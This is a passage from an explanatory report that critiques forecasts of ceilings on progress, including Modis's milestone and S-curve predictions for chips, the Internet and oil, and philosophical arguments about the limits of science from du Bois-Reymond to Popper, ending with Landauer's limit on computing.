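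A similar fit to the phases of the universe after the big bang had an $R^2$ of 0.999996, but Korotayev concedes that this correlation follows from the type of data and the definition of the rate. The same reasoning applies to the lists of Modis and Panov, because their events are also spread over billions of years and become more frequent towards the present.

Modis's way of merging his sources adds to the problem. He sorted the 302 dates into time bins that grow logarithmically wider further back in time, and took one milestone from each cluster. If each bin is about twice as wide as the one after it, the gaps between milestones will roughly halve each time, whatever happened in history. He says the choice was not arbitrary, because the clusters became obvious when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales. Even if he is right, the exponential pattern is partly a product of the binning.

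The crowding of milestones near the present could be an effect of hindsight. Modis argued in 2012 that because people remember recent events better than distant ones, fewer old events stand out, and that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. If he was right, fitting a curve to any such list should put the singularity soon after the list was compiled. Fits to the lists of 2002 and 2003 do put it in 2029 and 2027, but a real singularity in the late 2020s would also produce such dates.

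Modis has since argued that the greatest milestones should survive in memory, especially because the fit depends mostly on the short period since the Renaissance. This defence is reasonable. He also argues that he is unlikely to have missed recent milestones because people recognise the greatest ones quickly, as they did with the Internet and AI. This defence is weaker because he dates each milestone from when society began to feel its impact, not from the discovery, so a discovery that hasn't had its impact yet can't be on the list.

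Asking many experts could reduce the bias, but few took part. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and two suggested additions, as did two other scientists. The rest of the 2025 data came from Sagan, Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions Modis checked and edited. An older list by Richard Coren shows how much the choice of milestones can matter. Modis's method puts the peak of Coren's list at around 1860, 130 years earlier than the peak of Modis's own list. Modis called the agreement exceptionally good for such a short list, but also fortuitous.

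### Are the milestones equally important?

Modis calculates complexity from the dates alone, so the results follow from the assumption that all milestones are equally important. By his formula, the Internet added about ten times as much complexity as the Renaissance and the printing press, and about 100 times as much as the wheel and writing. The formula also makes the complexity of one milestone depend on the date of another. When he replaced his forecast milestone for 2033 with AI in 2023, the Internet's calculated complexity rose by 36%.

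In 2002 he defended treating the milestones as equally important by saying that he kept only the greatest ones. He argued that their average importance is large and the spread around it relatively small, so equality is a fair first approximation. In 2026 he added that they are broadly comparable because each reshaped later human development.

This defence is good enough for the long acceleration, because the values in the table rise by a factor of about 14,000 and no plausible difference in importance would cancel that. But the argument about a peak concerns the last few values, which differ by less than a factor of two. If the Internet and genome sequencing were only 60% as important as nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, the last two values would be equal. If they were twice as important, the last value would be more than three times the one before it. Nobody knows their relative importance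 precisely enough to choose between these cases.

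## How past forecasts of a ceiling turned out

The predicted slowdown in milestones can't be checked for decades, but several other forecasts of a ceiling already can. In a 2012 chapter against the idea of a singularity, Modis forecast that growth in computer chips, the American economy and Internet use would soon slow or stop. He also fitted S-curves to American oil production and world population. Chips, Internet use and American oil production have all gone well past his ceilings. He was right about AIDS deaths and may prove right about population.

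The table adds some of his earlier forecasts and three by other people. Sandberg and colleagues recount that the American geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. They also describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that forecast how many people COVID-19 would infect.

| Subject and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Main reason |
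|---|---|---|---|
| American oil output, 1956 | Peak around 1970 | Peaked in 1970, passed that level in 2018 | Fracking |
| World oil output, 1956 | Peak between 1985 and 2000 | Higher now than in 2000 | New fields and methods |
| Energy sources, 1980s | Gas replaces oil while coal fades | Coal held on at the expense of gas | Continued use of coal, especially in China |
| American AIDS deaths, data to 1988 | Level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s | Levelled off as forecast by 1995, then fell | Fewer new infections, then better drugs |
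| American Nobel laureates, 1990s | A fitted S-curve | 18% too low after ten years | Bad luck, according to the forecaster |
| Transistors per processor, 2012 | At most an eightfold rise, ending by the late 2020s | About 73-fold by 2026 | New ways of making and combining chips |
| American GDP, 2012 | Growth slows progressively from 2013 | No clear slowdown by 2023 | Too early to decide |
| Internet use, United States, 2012 | Stays at 72% | Over 90% | Smartphones |
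| Internet use, European Union, 2012 | Not much above 67% | Over 90% | Smartphones |
| Internet use elsewhere, 2012 | 33% after ten years | About 70% | Smartphones |
| Total American oil extracted, 2012 | A little over 200 billion barrels | About 250 billion and rising | Fracking |
| World population, 2012 | Below 10 billion until 2100 | 8.2 billion in 2025, growing more slowly | Too early to decide |
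| COVID-19, 2020 | 14.12 million infections worldwide | At least ten times as many by September 2021 | Later waves |

This is a convenience sample. Most of the forecasts come from one author, and critics tend to pick out forecasts that failed, so the share of failures may not be typical. The table also can't include forecasts such as Huebner's, that technology would reach 90% of its limit in 2018, because no official figures exist for how much technology is possible. Modis deserves credit for making forecasts that other people can score. The Innovation Show's *An S-Shaped Adventure 1 with Theodore Modis* points out that one of his books compares his own predictions with the data 20 years later, which forecasters generally avoid.

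There doesn't seem to be a systematic study of ceiling forecasts, but researchers have scored other kinds. Bryce Space and Technology, a consulting firm, set out to check at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, to see whether method, subject or time frame affected accuracy. Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters overestimate how long an event will take to happen about as often as they underestimate it. In the table, nearly all the numerical forecasts that missed were too low. Ceiling forecasts may therefore have a bias that event forecasts don't. This would be consistent with the tendency of fitted S-curves to flatten too early, but the table's examples weren't chosen in a way that can establish it.

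### Transistors

Modis based his ceiling for chips on a prediction by Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, rather than deriving it from the data. Moore expected three more generations of chips, so Modis assumed that transistor counts could double at most three more times, an eightfold increase. He then constrained his S-curve to level off by the late 2020s. The newest processor on his graph, Intel's Poulson, came out in 2012 with 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling was about 25 billion.

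Apple's M3 Max passed that level of 25 billion transistors in 2023, with 92 billion on one piece of silicon. NVIDIA's Vera processor has 227 billion, counting several pieces of silicon in one package, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Dominate The AI Markets With Its Rubin Platform*. Modis used data on Intel processors, and Intel also passed 25 billion, with a 2023 processor that has at least 44 billion transistors across four pieces of silicon.

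He took Poulson as evidence for the S-curve because it fell below his exponential. But Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and doubling that number every two years gives 3.3 billion for 2012, very close to Poulson's actual count. The same rule gives about 430 billion for 2026. Vera has slightly more than half that many, whereas the S-curve was too low by a factor of nine.

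Growth in the number of transistors on a chip has slowed a little, as it had before. Moore first described a doubling every year and revised this to every two years in 1975, while another Intel executive put it at 18 months. Modis read these changes as signs of an approaching ceiling, but slower exponential growth explains them just as well.

Modis also used the chip forecast to support a stricter version of his argument about Kurzweil's "knee". In 2006 he had argued that growth after that point would be less than a hundredfold. Based on chips, American oil and world population, he now concluded that it could be 14-fold at most, which he considered far too little for a singularity. Since he wrote, the number of transistors per processor has already risen five times as much as this limit.

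### The Internet

*The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) declared the boom over when 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere were online. Modis thought significant growth elsewhere would have to wait a couple of decades. In his 2012 chapter, the figure for the rest of the world had already risen to 18%, but he again declared the boom over.

Modis's new ceilings failed almost at once. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014), using figures from the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts American Internet use at 81% in 2012 and world use at 35%. Outside the United States and the European Union, the figure was roughly 30%, so most of the growth he expected over ten years had already happened. Surveys count Internet users in different ways, which might account for part of the gap between 72% and 81%, but American use has since passed 90%.

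Europeans were only a few years behind Americans, but Modis attributed Europe's lower figure mostly to culture. He argued that Europeans accept less change than Americans, noting that they own fewer cars and never went to the moon.

He did say that Internet use in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor. But he expected a decade of slow growth first, because his rule of thumb for successive S-curves is that periods of fast and slow growth last about equally long. Outside Europe and the United States, the share of people online rose by about three percentage points a year both before and after 2012, with no visible pause. He had reasoned that poorer countries would first need more infrastructure, but mobile networks were much quicker to build than the fixed lines earlier users had depended on.

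### The American economy

The GDP forecast is harder to judge. Modis found that a logistic curve fitted American GDP since the late 1920s about three times better than an exponential did, by a standard measure of misfit. He also found that the economy had almost reached the curve's midpoint. A logistic curve rises as much in the ten years after its midpoint as in the ten years before. Measured in 2017 dollars, annual American output rose by about $3 trillion between 2003 and 2013, and by nearly $5 trillion between 2013 and 2023. But the earlier decade included a severe recession, which makes the later one look better.

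The size of the economy hardly distinguishes the two curves yet. If growth was 2.5% a year in 2013, a logistic curve at its midpoint implies that GDP would rise by 24% over the next ten years, while steady growth implies 28%. GDP actually rose by about 27%, which is closer to steady growth, but one bad recession could have reversed the result. Forecasters may need another decade or two to tell which curve is right.

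### Peak oil

Hubbert's forecast for oil production in the United States seemed right for almost 50 years. Production peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had nearly halved. Then companies combined fracking with horizontal drilling, and in 2018 production passed its old peak. It is now over 13 million barrels a day.

His forecast of a world peak failed sooner, and many later forecasts failed too. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of papers announcing that the peak was near, while production kept increasing. These forecasters had plenty of data, and they were right that the Earth's oil is finite. But the amount that companies can profitably extract depends on the price and on extraction methods, and both have changed a lot since 1956.

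Modis fitted his curve to the total amount of oil extracted in the United States. He estimated that the total had reached about 20% of its ceiling in 1951. Americans had extracted about 42 billion barrels by then, which implies a ceiling of around 210 billion. The total is now about 250 billion barrels and is growing by nearly 5 billion a year.

### Forecasts that worked, and excuses for those that didn't

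Modis's best forecast was of AIDS deaths. In the late 1980s, other people's forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and some people worried about the survival of the human species. Modis fitted an S-curve to the data up to 1988 and concluded that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths. The data followed his curve until 1995. This was partly luck, because when he updated the curve ten years later, he found that some of the old figures had been off by as much as 80%.

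He believes that AIDS levelled off because American society controlled it through "subconscious collective concern". A simpler explanation is that new infections had peaked in the mid-1980s, and people who caught the virus typically lived about ten more years. Effective drugs then cut deaths by more than half, so the level he forecast was a peak rather than a plateau.

World population has also stayed close to his curve so far. The United Nations now expects the population to peak slightly above 10 billion in the 2080s, so he may be nearly right.

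Modis says his forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", by which he means every kind of event that happened during the period the data cover. A nuclear war would excuse a failed forecast, but a powerful new product from a competitor would not, if competitors had launched such products before. This rule is sensible, but it counts against his forecast for chips, because engineers had been inventing new ways to fit more transistors on a chip throughout the 40 years his data cover. Fracking is a less clear case, though oil companies had also adopted new drilling methods before.

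He was less strict about energy. A graph he first drew in the 1980s showed natural gas taking over from oil while coal declined, and he thought an energy source's future could be predicted from its early growth. Twenty years later, Modis acknowledged that coal had not declined as the graph predicted. But he kept the curve, arguing that the growing gap between it and actual coal use would put pressure on the system, which environmentalists would express. If a departure from the curve only means that pressure to return to it is building, it's hard to see what could show that the curve is wrong.

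### When one technology takes over from another

Many of these forecasts failed because, as one way of doing something approached its limit, people found another. Fracking took over from conventional wells, and smartphones took over from desktop computers.

Computer processors are a clear example. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor took 740,000 steps a second in 1971, and the fastest Pentium 4 took 3.8 billion in 2004, so clock speed had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, processors would now take more than a trillion steps a second, but the fastest ordinary ones take about 6 billion.

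The problem was heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $f$ is the clock speed, $V$ is the voltage, and $C$ depends on the size and number of the parts being switched. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so they could raise the clock speed without making the chip much hotter. By the mid-2000s they could hardly lower it further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when they were supposed to be off. Any large increase in clock speed would then have made the chip too hot.

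Chipmakers still had more transistors to work with each year, so they used them to do many calculations at once. NVIDIA says its Rubin AI chip, released in 2026, can do 130 trillion calculations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. That is more than 8,000 times as many as the fastest Pentium 4 could do, even though chips like Rubin have lower clock speeds. A forecaster in 2005 would have been right to predict that clock speed would level off, but wrong to conclude that computing power would level off too.

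Parallel chips are not a perfect replacement for faster ones, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier steps. If a fraction $s$ of a program has to run in sequence, then $N$ processors can speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

When $s$, the share of a program's running time that can't be split among processors, is 5%, a thousand processors make the program 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. The plateau in clock speed therefore still limits some programs, while others, such as those that train AI systems, run much faster on parallel chips.

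NVIDIA's figures show a more recent plateau. Rubin does 33 trillion of the more precise 64-bit calculations per second, slightly fewer than the 34 trillion of Hopper, a chip from two generations earlier, while the figure for 32-bit calculations nearly doubled. NVIDIA explains that programs using 64-bit calculations spend much of their time waiting for data, so extra 64-bit circuits would often go unused. For the large multiplications that many scientific programs rely on, Rubin instead combines several less precise calculations, which makes it about three times as fast as Hopper at this task. The 64-bit figures alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence of a limit.

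### A larger S-curve

Modis replies to the argument that new technologies keep taking over. He accepts that a new S-curve often starts where the last one ends, but says that the whole series follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the Italian railway network, which grew in three waves.

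Good evidence independent of the curve points to a larger ceiling for the elements. Each element has a different number of protons, so chemists could use the gaps in the periodic table to count the missing elements.

Without such evidence, the larger ceiling is very hard to estimate. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 that stayed below 10 billion, but when he used data since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, to be reached by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. He also describes this second curve as 23% complete, which would put the ceiling at about 26 billion, so one of the two figures must be wrong. He suggests that the smaller S-curve could be the first of several, and cites a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support about a trillion people. If the larger ceiling can be 100 times higher than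 the smaller one, its existence is little reason to expect growth to stop soon.

Modis proposes a way to locate the larger ceiling from the smaller curves. In his model, each technology in a series lasts longest near the middle of the larger curve and is replaced more quickly near the beginning and end. Suppose a worker who loads computers onto trucks notices that the names on the boxes are changing three times as often as they used to. According to Modis, the worker could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

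He applied this method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had been the newest version for more than five years, but Vista lasted only 57% as long, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long. He concluded that Windows would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012 and would reach its limit in the late 2020s. But Windows 10 was the newest version from 2015 to 2021, longer than XP. By his method, this moves the midpoint of the larger curve to Windows 10, which means Windows was less than half exhausted in 2012.

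The method always has this problem, because nobody can know whether the longest-lasting version has already appeared. If a version lasts 41% as long as the longest one so far, the larger curve could be 80% complete or only 20% complete. A limit that applied to every possible successor would be much better evidence of a ceiling. Physics sets some such limits on computing, but they don't depend on S-curves.

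### Plateaus that last

Sometimes no new technology takes over. The DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 reached about 900 in 1958. If speeds had continued to rise at the same rate, airliners would have reached about 2,400 kilometres an hour by 1980. Concorde came close, carrying passengers at up to about 2,200 kilometres an hour from 1976. But it burned far more fuel per passenger than other airliners, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Airlines retired it in 2003, and today's airliners are about as fast as the 707.

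This limit is economic rather than physical, since Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but it has lasted almost 70 years. Someone who predicted in 1970 that most passengers would still be flying below the speed of sound in 2026 would have been right, without needing to claim that they always would.

Modis expects demand to limit computing in a similar way. He points out that people no longer want ever faster cars or ever thinner pocket calculators. He therefore expects computing power to end up at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's figure of 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, or at most 10<sup>25</sup>, mostly because nobody will want more. 200 million of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would reach that limit at the top speed NVIDIA gives, which applies only to very imprecise calculations. Demand could still level off before then, but the comparison with calculators is weak because a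 thinner calculator only does the same job, while cheaper computing has repeatedly led people to find new uses for it.

Even a long plateau can end without much warning. From the mid-1920s, road deaths in the United States stayed close to 24 per 100,000 people a year for about half a century, despite large changes in the number of cars, their speed and the law. Modis took this as a sign that society keeps deaths at a level it is willing to tolerate. When the rate fell after 1980, he said it was because people were flying instead of driving. But Americans now drive about twice as many miles as they did in 1980, and the death rate is about 12 per 100,000. Safer cars, wider use of seat belts and less drunk driving are much more likely explanations.

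## Arguments that science must end or can never end

The forecasts of oil, chips and Internet use all extended past measurements into the future. Some scientists and philosophers have instead argued from the nature of knowledge that science must end, or that it never can. A slowing trend makes little difference to these arguments because they depend on premises about knowledge.

### Questions that nobody can answer

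In August 1872 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told a meeting of scientists and doctors in Leipzig that they would never understand what matter and force are, or how matter produces consciousness. He ended with the word "Ignorabimus", Latin for "we will not know". In outline, du Bois-Reymond, in *Über die Grenzen des Naturerkennens* ("On the limits of our knowledge of nature"), reasoned as follows:

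1. To explain something in nature is to show how it results from the motions of atoms and the forces between them.
2. The best possible knower is a mind imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows the position and motion of every atom and can calculate the whole past and future.
3. Human minds differ from that mind only in degree, so whatever it cannot explain, people cannot explain either.
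4. Even Laplace's mind could not explain what matter and force are, or why any motion of atoms should come with a feeling.

The comparison with Laplace's mind allows du Bois-Reymond to say "never" instead of "not yet". When the biologist Ernst Haeckel objected that people might one day evolve much better brains, du Bois-Reymond replied that even those would fall short of Laplace's mind.

His argument about matter is that the idea of an indivisible atom leads to a contradiction. If an atom fills some space, however small, it is hard to see why nobody could divide it. If it is only a point, its forces have nothing to come from. He thought people run into this contradiction because they can only picture tiny things as smaller versions of things they have handled.

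*Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, an abridged English translation of du Bois-Reymond's lecture, contains his argument that even complete knowledge of the brain would not explain consciousness. Scientists who knew the brain as exactly as astronomers know the planets could say which atoms move, and how, when someone hears music or has a toothache. But they would still find only matter in motion, and he thought carbon and hydrogen atoms should be indifferent to how they lie or move. He did not doubt that minds depend on brains. If someone rebuilt Julius Caesar atom by atom as he stood at the Rubicon, he said, the copy would have all of Caesar's memories and ambitions, but its maker still wouldn't understand how the atoms produced them.

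In 1880 du Bois-Reymond extended his list to seven "world riddles":

| Riddle | Can science ever solve it? |
|---|---|
| Nature of matter and force | No |
| Origin of motion | No |
| Origin of life | Yes, though it is a very hard problem in mechanics |
| Apparent purpose in nature | Apparently, through natural selection |
| Origin of simple sensations | No |
| Rational thought and language | Yes, once sensation is given |
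| Free will | Undecided |

Later physics has undermined the first premise. Physicists have split the atom and now describe its parts with quantum fields, which don't require anyone to picture tiny hard lumps. The puzzle about indivisible atoms therefore went away without anyone solving it. People can still ask what a quantum field is, and explanations have to stop somewhere, since nothing more basic exists to explain the most basic things. But this only limits how far back one chain of "why" questions can go.

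The argument about consciousness is much stronger, and many philosophers still consider the problem unsolved. Du Bois-Reymond discussed the objection that matter might start to feel when its parts are small enough and arranged in the right way, just as charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre become gunpowder only when they are ground up and mixed. He thought the comparison was misleading because motion can only produce more motion, so mechanics can explain an explosion but not a feeling, which isn't a motion. That seems right, but it only shows that mechanics can't explain consciousness. A later science might use concepts that nobody had in 1872, as physics has already done for matter.

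Even if he was right that all three riddles are insoluble, they would not set an upper limit on the total amount of knowledge. He thought science could in principle fully explain how muscles contract, plants grow and an egg develops.

### "We shall know"

The Munich botanist Carl Nägeli replied that "we know and we shall know", provided that people settle for human knowledge and don't demand divine knowledge. Du Bois-Reymond retorted that such critics only thought they disagreed with him. The socialist philosopher Joseph Dietzgen attacked both professors in 1878. Du Bois-Reymond had called mechanical explanations a substitute for real ones, and Dietzgen joked that science would then produce chicory, a coffee substitute, instead of coffee. Much of this dispute was about what counts as knowledge, which no discovery could settle.

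The most famous reply came in David Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1902), a lecture he gave in Paris in 1900. In a passage reproduced in *Hilbert's Challenge*, he said that all mathematicians are convinced that every definite problem can be settled, either by an answer or by a proof that no solution is possible. He admitted that nobody had proved this, but concluded that "in mathematics there is no ignorabimus". In Königsberg in 1930, he said the same of natural science.

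Hilbert's reply conflicts with du Bois-Reymond less than it seems to, because Hilbert counted a problem as settled if someone proved that it couldn't be solved. For more than 2,000 years people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible, which settled the problem in Hilbert's sense. If du Bois-Reymond had proved that nobody can explain consciousness, Hilbert could have counted that problem as settled too.

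### Undecidable problems

Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, points out that the young logician Kurt Gödel also lectured in Königsberg, the day before Hilbert did. Gödel had found that if a list of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and follows a rule that a computer could check, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a related result about computer programs. He showed that no program can determine, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that reads any program's code, predicts whether that program will stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

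Unlike most of the limits in this report, these have been proved, but they don't limit how much people can know. A set of axioms can leave some questions open and still have infinitely many theorems, just as the odd numbers leave out every even number but never run out. Mathematicians can also add an axiom that settles an open question. Gödel's theorem implies that the larger set will leave a different question open, so no such list of axioms will ever complete mathematics.

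Turing's theorem likewise rules out a single method for telling whether any given program will eventually stop, but people can often find the answer for a particular program. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of the simplest Turing machines, those with two symbols and up to five states, eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Logicians have also built two-symbol machines with fewer than a thousand states whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't settle. At some size between these two, mathematicians would need new axioms to decide every case.

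### Have scientists already made the great discoveries?

The American science journalist John Horgan made a different kind of claim in *The End of Science* (1996). He was writing about pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it. He argued that it will never again produce insights as deep as natural selection, the double helix, the Big Bang, relativity and quantum mechanics. His argument has three main premises:

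1. Nature holds only a finite number of discoveries that deep.
2. Scientists have already made most of those that they can test.
3. The remaining work will fill in details, apply what people already know, or consist of speculation that no experiment can check.

The physicist Richard Feynman compared discovering the laws of nature to discovering America, which people can only do once. The comparison makes the first premise plausible, since nobody can discover the structure of DNA again. But nobody knows how many deep discoveries there are, and even a finite number could be a thousand times as many as scientists have made so far.

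Horgan's point about experiments is better. The Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around, smashes protons together at the highest energies physicists have reached in a laboratory. Many physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to merge at energies about a million billion times higher. A collider with the same magnets would need a ring roughly 2,500 light years around to reach those energies. If colliders were the only way to test a theory of quantum gravity, physicists would have no practical way to confirm one. But astronomers might find traces of such energies from the early universe, so the limit applies only to colliders.

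Critics often reply that people have said this before. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that scientists had probably established most of the great principles of physics. X-rays followed in 1895, the first quantum theory in 1900 and relativity in 1905. Michelson knew physics very well, so his mistake is a good reason not to trust a scientist's feeling that little is left to find. It doesn't prove that Horgan is wrong, and he can still argue that things are different now.

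Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied in 1999 that whenever scientists answer a question they move on to a new kind of question, and that the supply seems endless. This doesn't quite answer Horgan, who accepts that scientists will always have work to do. The reply would refute him only if some of the new questions led to discoveries as deep as the earlier ones.

People can disagree about whether any discovery since 1996 has been revolutionary. Physicists detected the Higgs boson in 2012 and gravitational waves in 2015, but both confirmed theories that were decades old, as Horgan would have expected. Astronomers made a more surprising discovery in 1998, that the universe's expansion is accelerating. They attribute this to dark energy, which seems to make up about two thirds of the universe and which nobody understands. Those who agree with Horgan can call this a refinement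 of the Big Bang theory, while others can call it the first sign of a revolution. It may be too early to tell, since it took decades for people to see how much quantum theory had changed physics.

Horgan has largely kept to his view. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces of nature by 2020, and he won the bet. He deserves credit for a forecast that could have failed, but the bet was fairly safe. The prize for predicting the Higgs boson came 49 years after the prediction, so even a correct unified theory might not have earned one in time. In *Mind-Body Problems* (2018), he argues that science will never find a single, objectively true account of how mind and body are related, a position close to du Bois-Reymond's.

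If Horgan is right, there is a limit to how many revolutions pure science can have, but technology could still advance a very long way. NVIDIA's Vera processor has about 40,000 times as many transistors as Intel's leading processor of 1996, and the engineers behind this increase relied mostly on quantum mechanics from the 1920s and 1930s. A forecast that depends on better engineering could therefore come true even if Horgan is right about physics.

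### Endless questions, ever slower answers

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) and *The Limits of Science* (1984) that science can never end. Following Immanuel Kant, he held that every answer raises new questions. For example, nobody could ask what genes are made of before knowing that genes exist. If each answer makes at least one new question possible, scientists can never run out of questions.

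Rescher did not conclude that progress would stay fast. He compared research to an arms race against nature, in which scientists need more powerful instruments for each new round because they have already found what the old instruments could detect. As a rough rule, he thought that knowledge of the first rank grows only with the logarithm of the work that goes into it:

$$K = \log_{10} E$$

Here $E$ is the total effort so far, and $K$ is the number of equally important steps scientists have taken. Each step then takes ten times as much total effort as the one before. The estimates for the American economy imply nearly the same ratio between one doubling of productivity and the next.

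If scientists put in one unit of effort a year, they complete the first step by year 10, the second by year 100 and the third by year 1,000. The steps never stop, but the fourth takes another 9,000 years. If total effort instead grows by 5% a year, a new step arrives about every 47 years. Progress could therefore look steady until the number of scientists stopped growing exponentially.

Unlimited questions are therefore compatible with progress that slows almost to nothing, and the number of open questions can even rise as it slows. Suppose a field has ten open questions and every answer raises two new ones. The first answer takes a team one year, the second takes two years, the third three, and so on. After 55 years the team has ten answers, 20 open questions and an 11-year wait for the next answer. After 5,050 years it has 100 answers, 110 open questions and a 101-year wait.

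Under Rescher's rule, there is a ceiling only if the total amount of effort is finite. A civilisation that could do a million times as much research as it has so far would get about six more steps. Anyone living between two of those steps might easily conclude that Horgan was right, because it is hard to distinguish a discovery 9,000 years away from one that will never come.

Rescher's premise that every answer raises a new question is a generalisation from history, and he can't prove that it will always hold. Hilbert similarly observed in 1900 that each age either solves its problems or drops them as unprofitable and replaces them with new ones. The new questions also need not be important. After measuring the mass of the electron to ten decimal places, physicists can ask about the eleventh, and they could continue this way for a very long time without learning much about nature. Rescher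 replies that later steps can matter as much as earlier ones and only cost more. That may be true, but checking it would require a way to measure the importance of discoveries, and the problems with milestone lists suggest that nobody has a good one.

### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, denied that anyone can predict the growth of knowledge at all. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was "historicism", his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to predict the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his claim to have refuted them "for strictly logical reasons". The argument has five steps:

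1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history that predicts it in the way that physics predicts the motions of planets.
5. The main aim of historicism is therefore mistaken, and historicism collapses.

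The argument depends on its second step, which Popper defends by saying that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Suppose that in 1975 a doctor had been able to predict, with good evidence, that researchers would find that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. The doctor would then have known this in 1975, and the researchers would have had nothing left to discover in the 1980s.

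This argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, though people sometimes predict a result before anyone has enough evidence to know it. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists who expected to find it were right. But their prediction was a good guess, and they couldn't have known it was true without doing the experiment.

Popper also limited his conclusion to the claim that history is unpredictable to the extent that new knowledge affects it. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire mentions a related objection, that Marx described tendencies, not inevitable events. If so, Popper's argument doesn't apply to Marx. It also wouldn't apply to a forecaster who says that growth will probably slow if funding stays flat.

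### Predicting the amount of progress

Forecasts of a ceiling are usually about how much people will discover, not what. Popper's logical point doesn't rule these out, because people can know that an answer is coming without knowing the answer. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its scientists planned to read nearly all of the human genome by 2005, and they finished in 2003. They forecast the amount of knowledge well, even though nobody in 1990 could have written down the sequence.

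The genome was an unusually easy case because its length was roughly known and scientists already had a working method. In most fields, the amount of progress depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. To forecast the computing power of the year 2000 correctly, someone in 1930 would have needed to allow for the transistor without knowing what it was. So although Popper's argument doesn't logically cover amounts, long-range forecasts of amounts often run into the same problem in practice.

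Another of Popper's arguments bears more directly on trends. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says that scientists have to test any law on new cases, and that watching a single unique process can't help anyone foresee how it will develop. Observing one caterpillar, however carefully, won't help someone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Elsewhere in the book he says that a trend is not a law, and that a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade.

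The history of human knowledge as a whole is a single process, so Popper's warning applies to Price's exponential, Huebner's bell curve and the milestone lists. It applies less to individual technologies because there have been many, so forecasters can check whether a method that worked for one works for others. Popper also seems too strict in saying that observing a single process doesn't help at all in predicting its future. Someone who has watched a caterpillar for a week has some reason to expect that it will still be a caterpillar tomorrow, though much less reason to expect that it will still be one next year.

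People sometimes use arguments like Popper's against predictions of endless growth or of a technological singularity. If the arguments work there, they work equally well against predictions of a ceiling. Forecasting endless growth means assuming that useful discoveries will always turn up, and forecasting a ceiling means assuming that no discovery will raise it. Both are claims about the future growth of knowledge. Hubbert could have been sure that American oil production would peak for good in 1970 only if he had known that fracking would never become profitable.

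Popper did allow one kind of negative prediction. He thought of the laws of nature as prohibitions, and one of his examples is that nobody can carry water in a sieve. If such a law is correct, a forecaster can use it without guessing what anyone will discover. Physics sets limits of this kind on computing hardware.

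## Physical limits to computing

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed this limit in 1961. It follows from thermodynamics rather than from a curve fitted to data. Other physicists have calculated how many operations a kilogram of matter could perform in a second. Today's chips are very far from both limits, but engineers who keep using ordinary transistors will probably run into other obstacles much sooner.

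### Landauer's limit

To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before, so that nobody can recover the old value. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why this costs energy. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. If a bit ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, the difference must survive somewhere else. If it survives in another part of the computer, the bit has only moved. If it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, it becomes heat, and the amount is at least

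$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Physicists first measured this heat for a single bit in 2012. The formula gives the heat released when a bit is erased infinitely slowly, and erasing it faster releases more.

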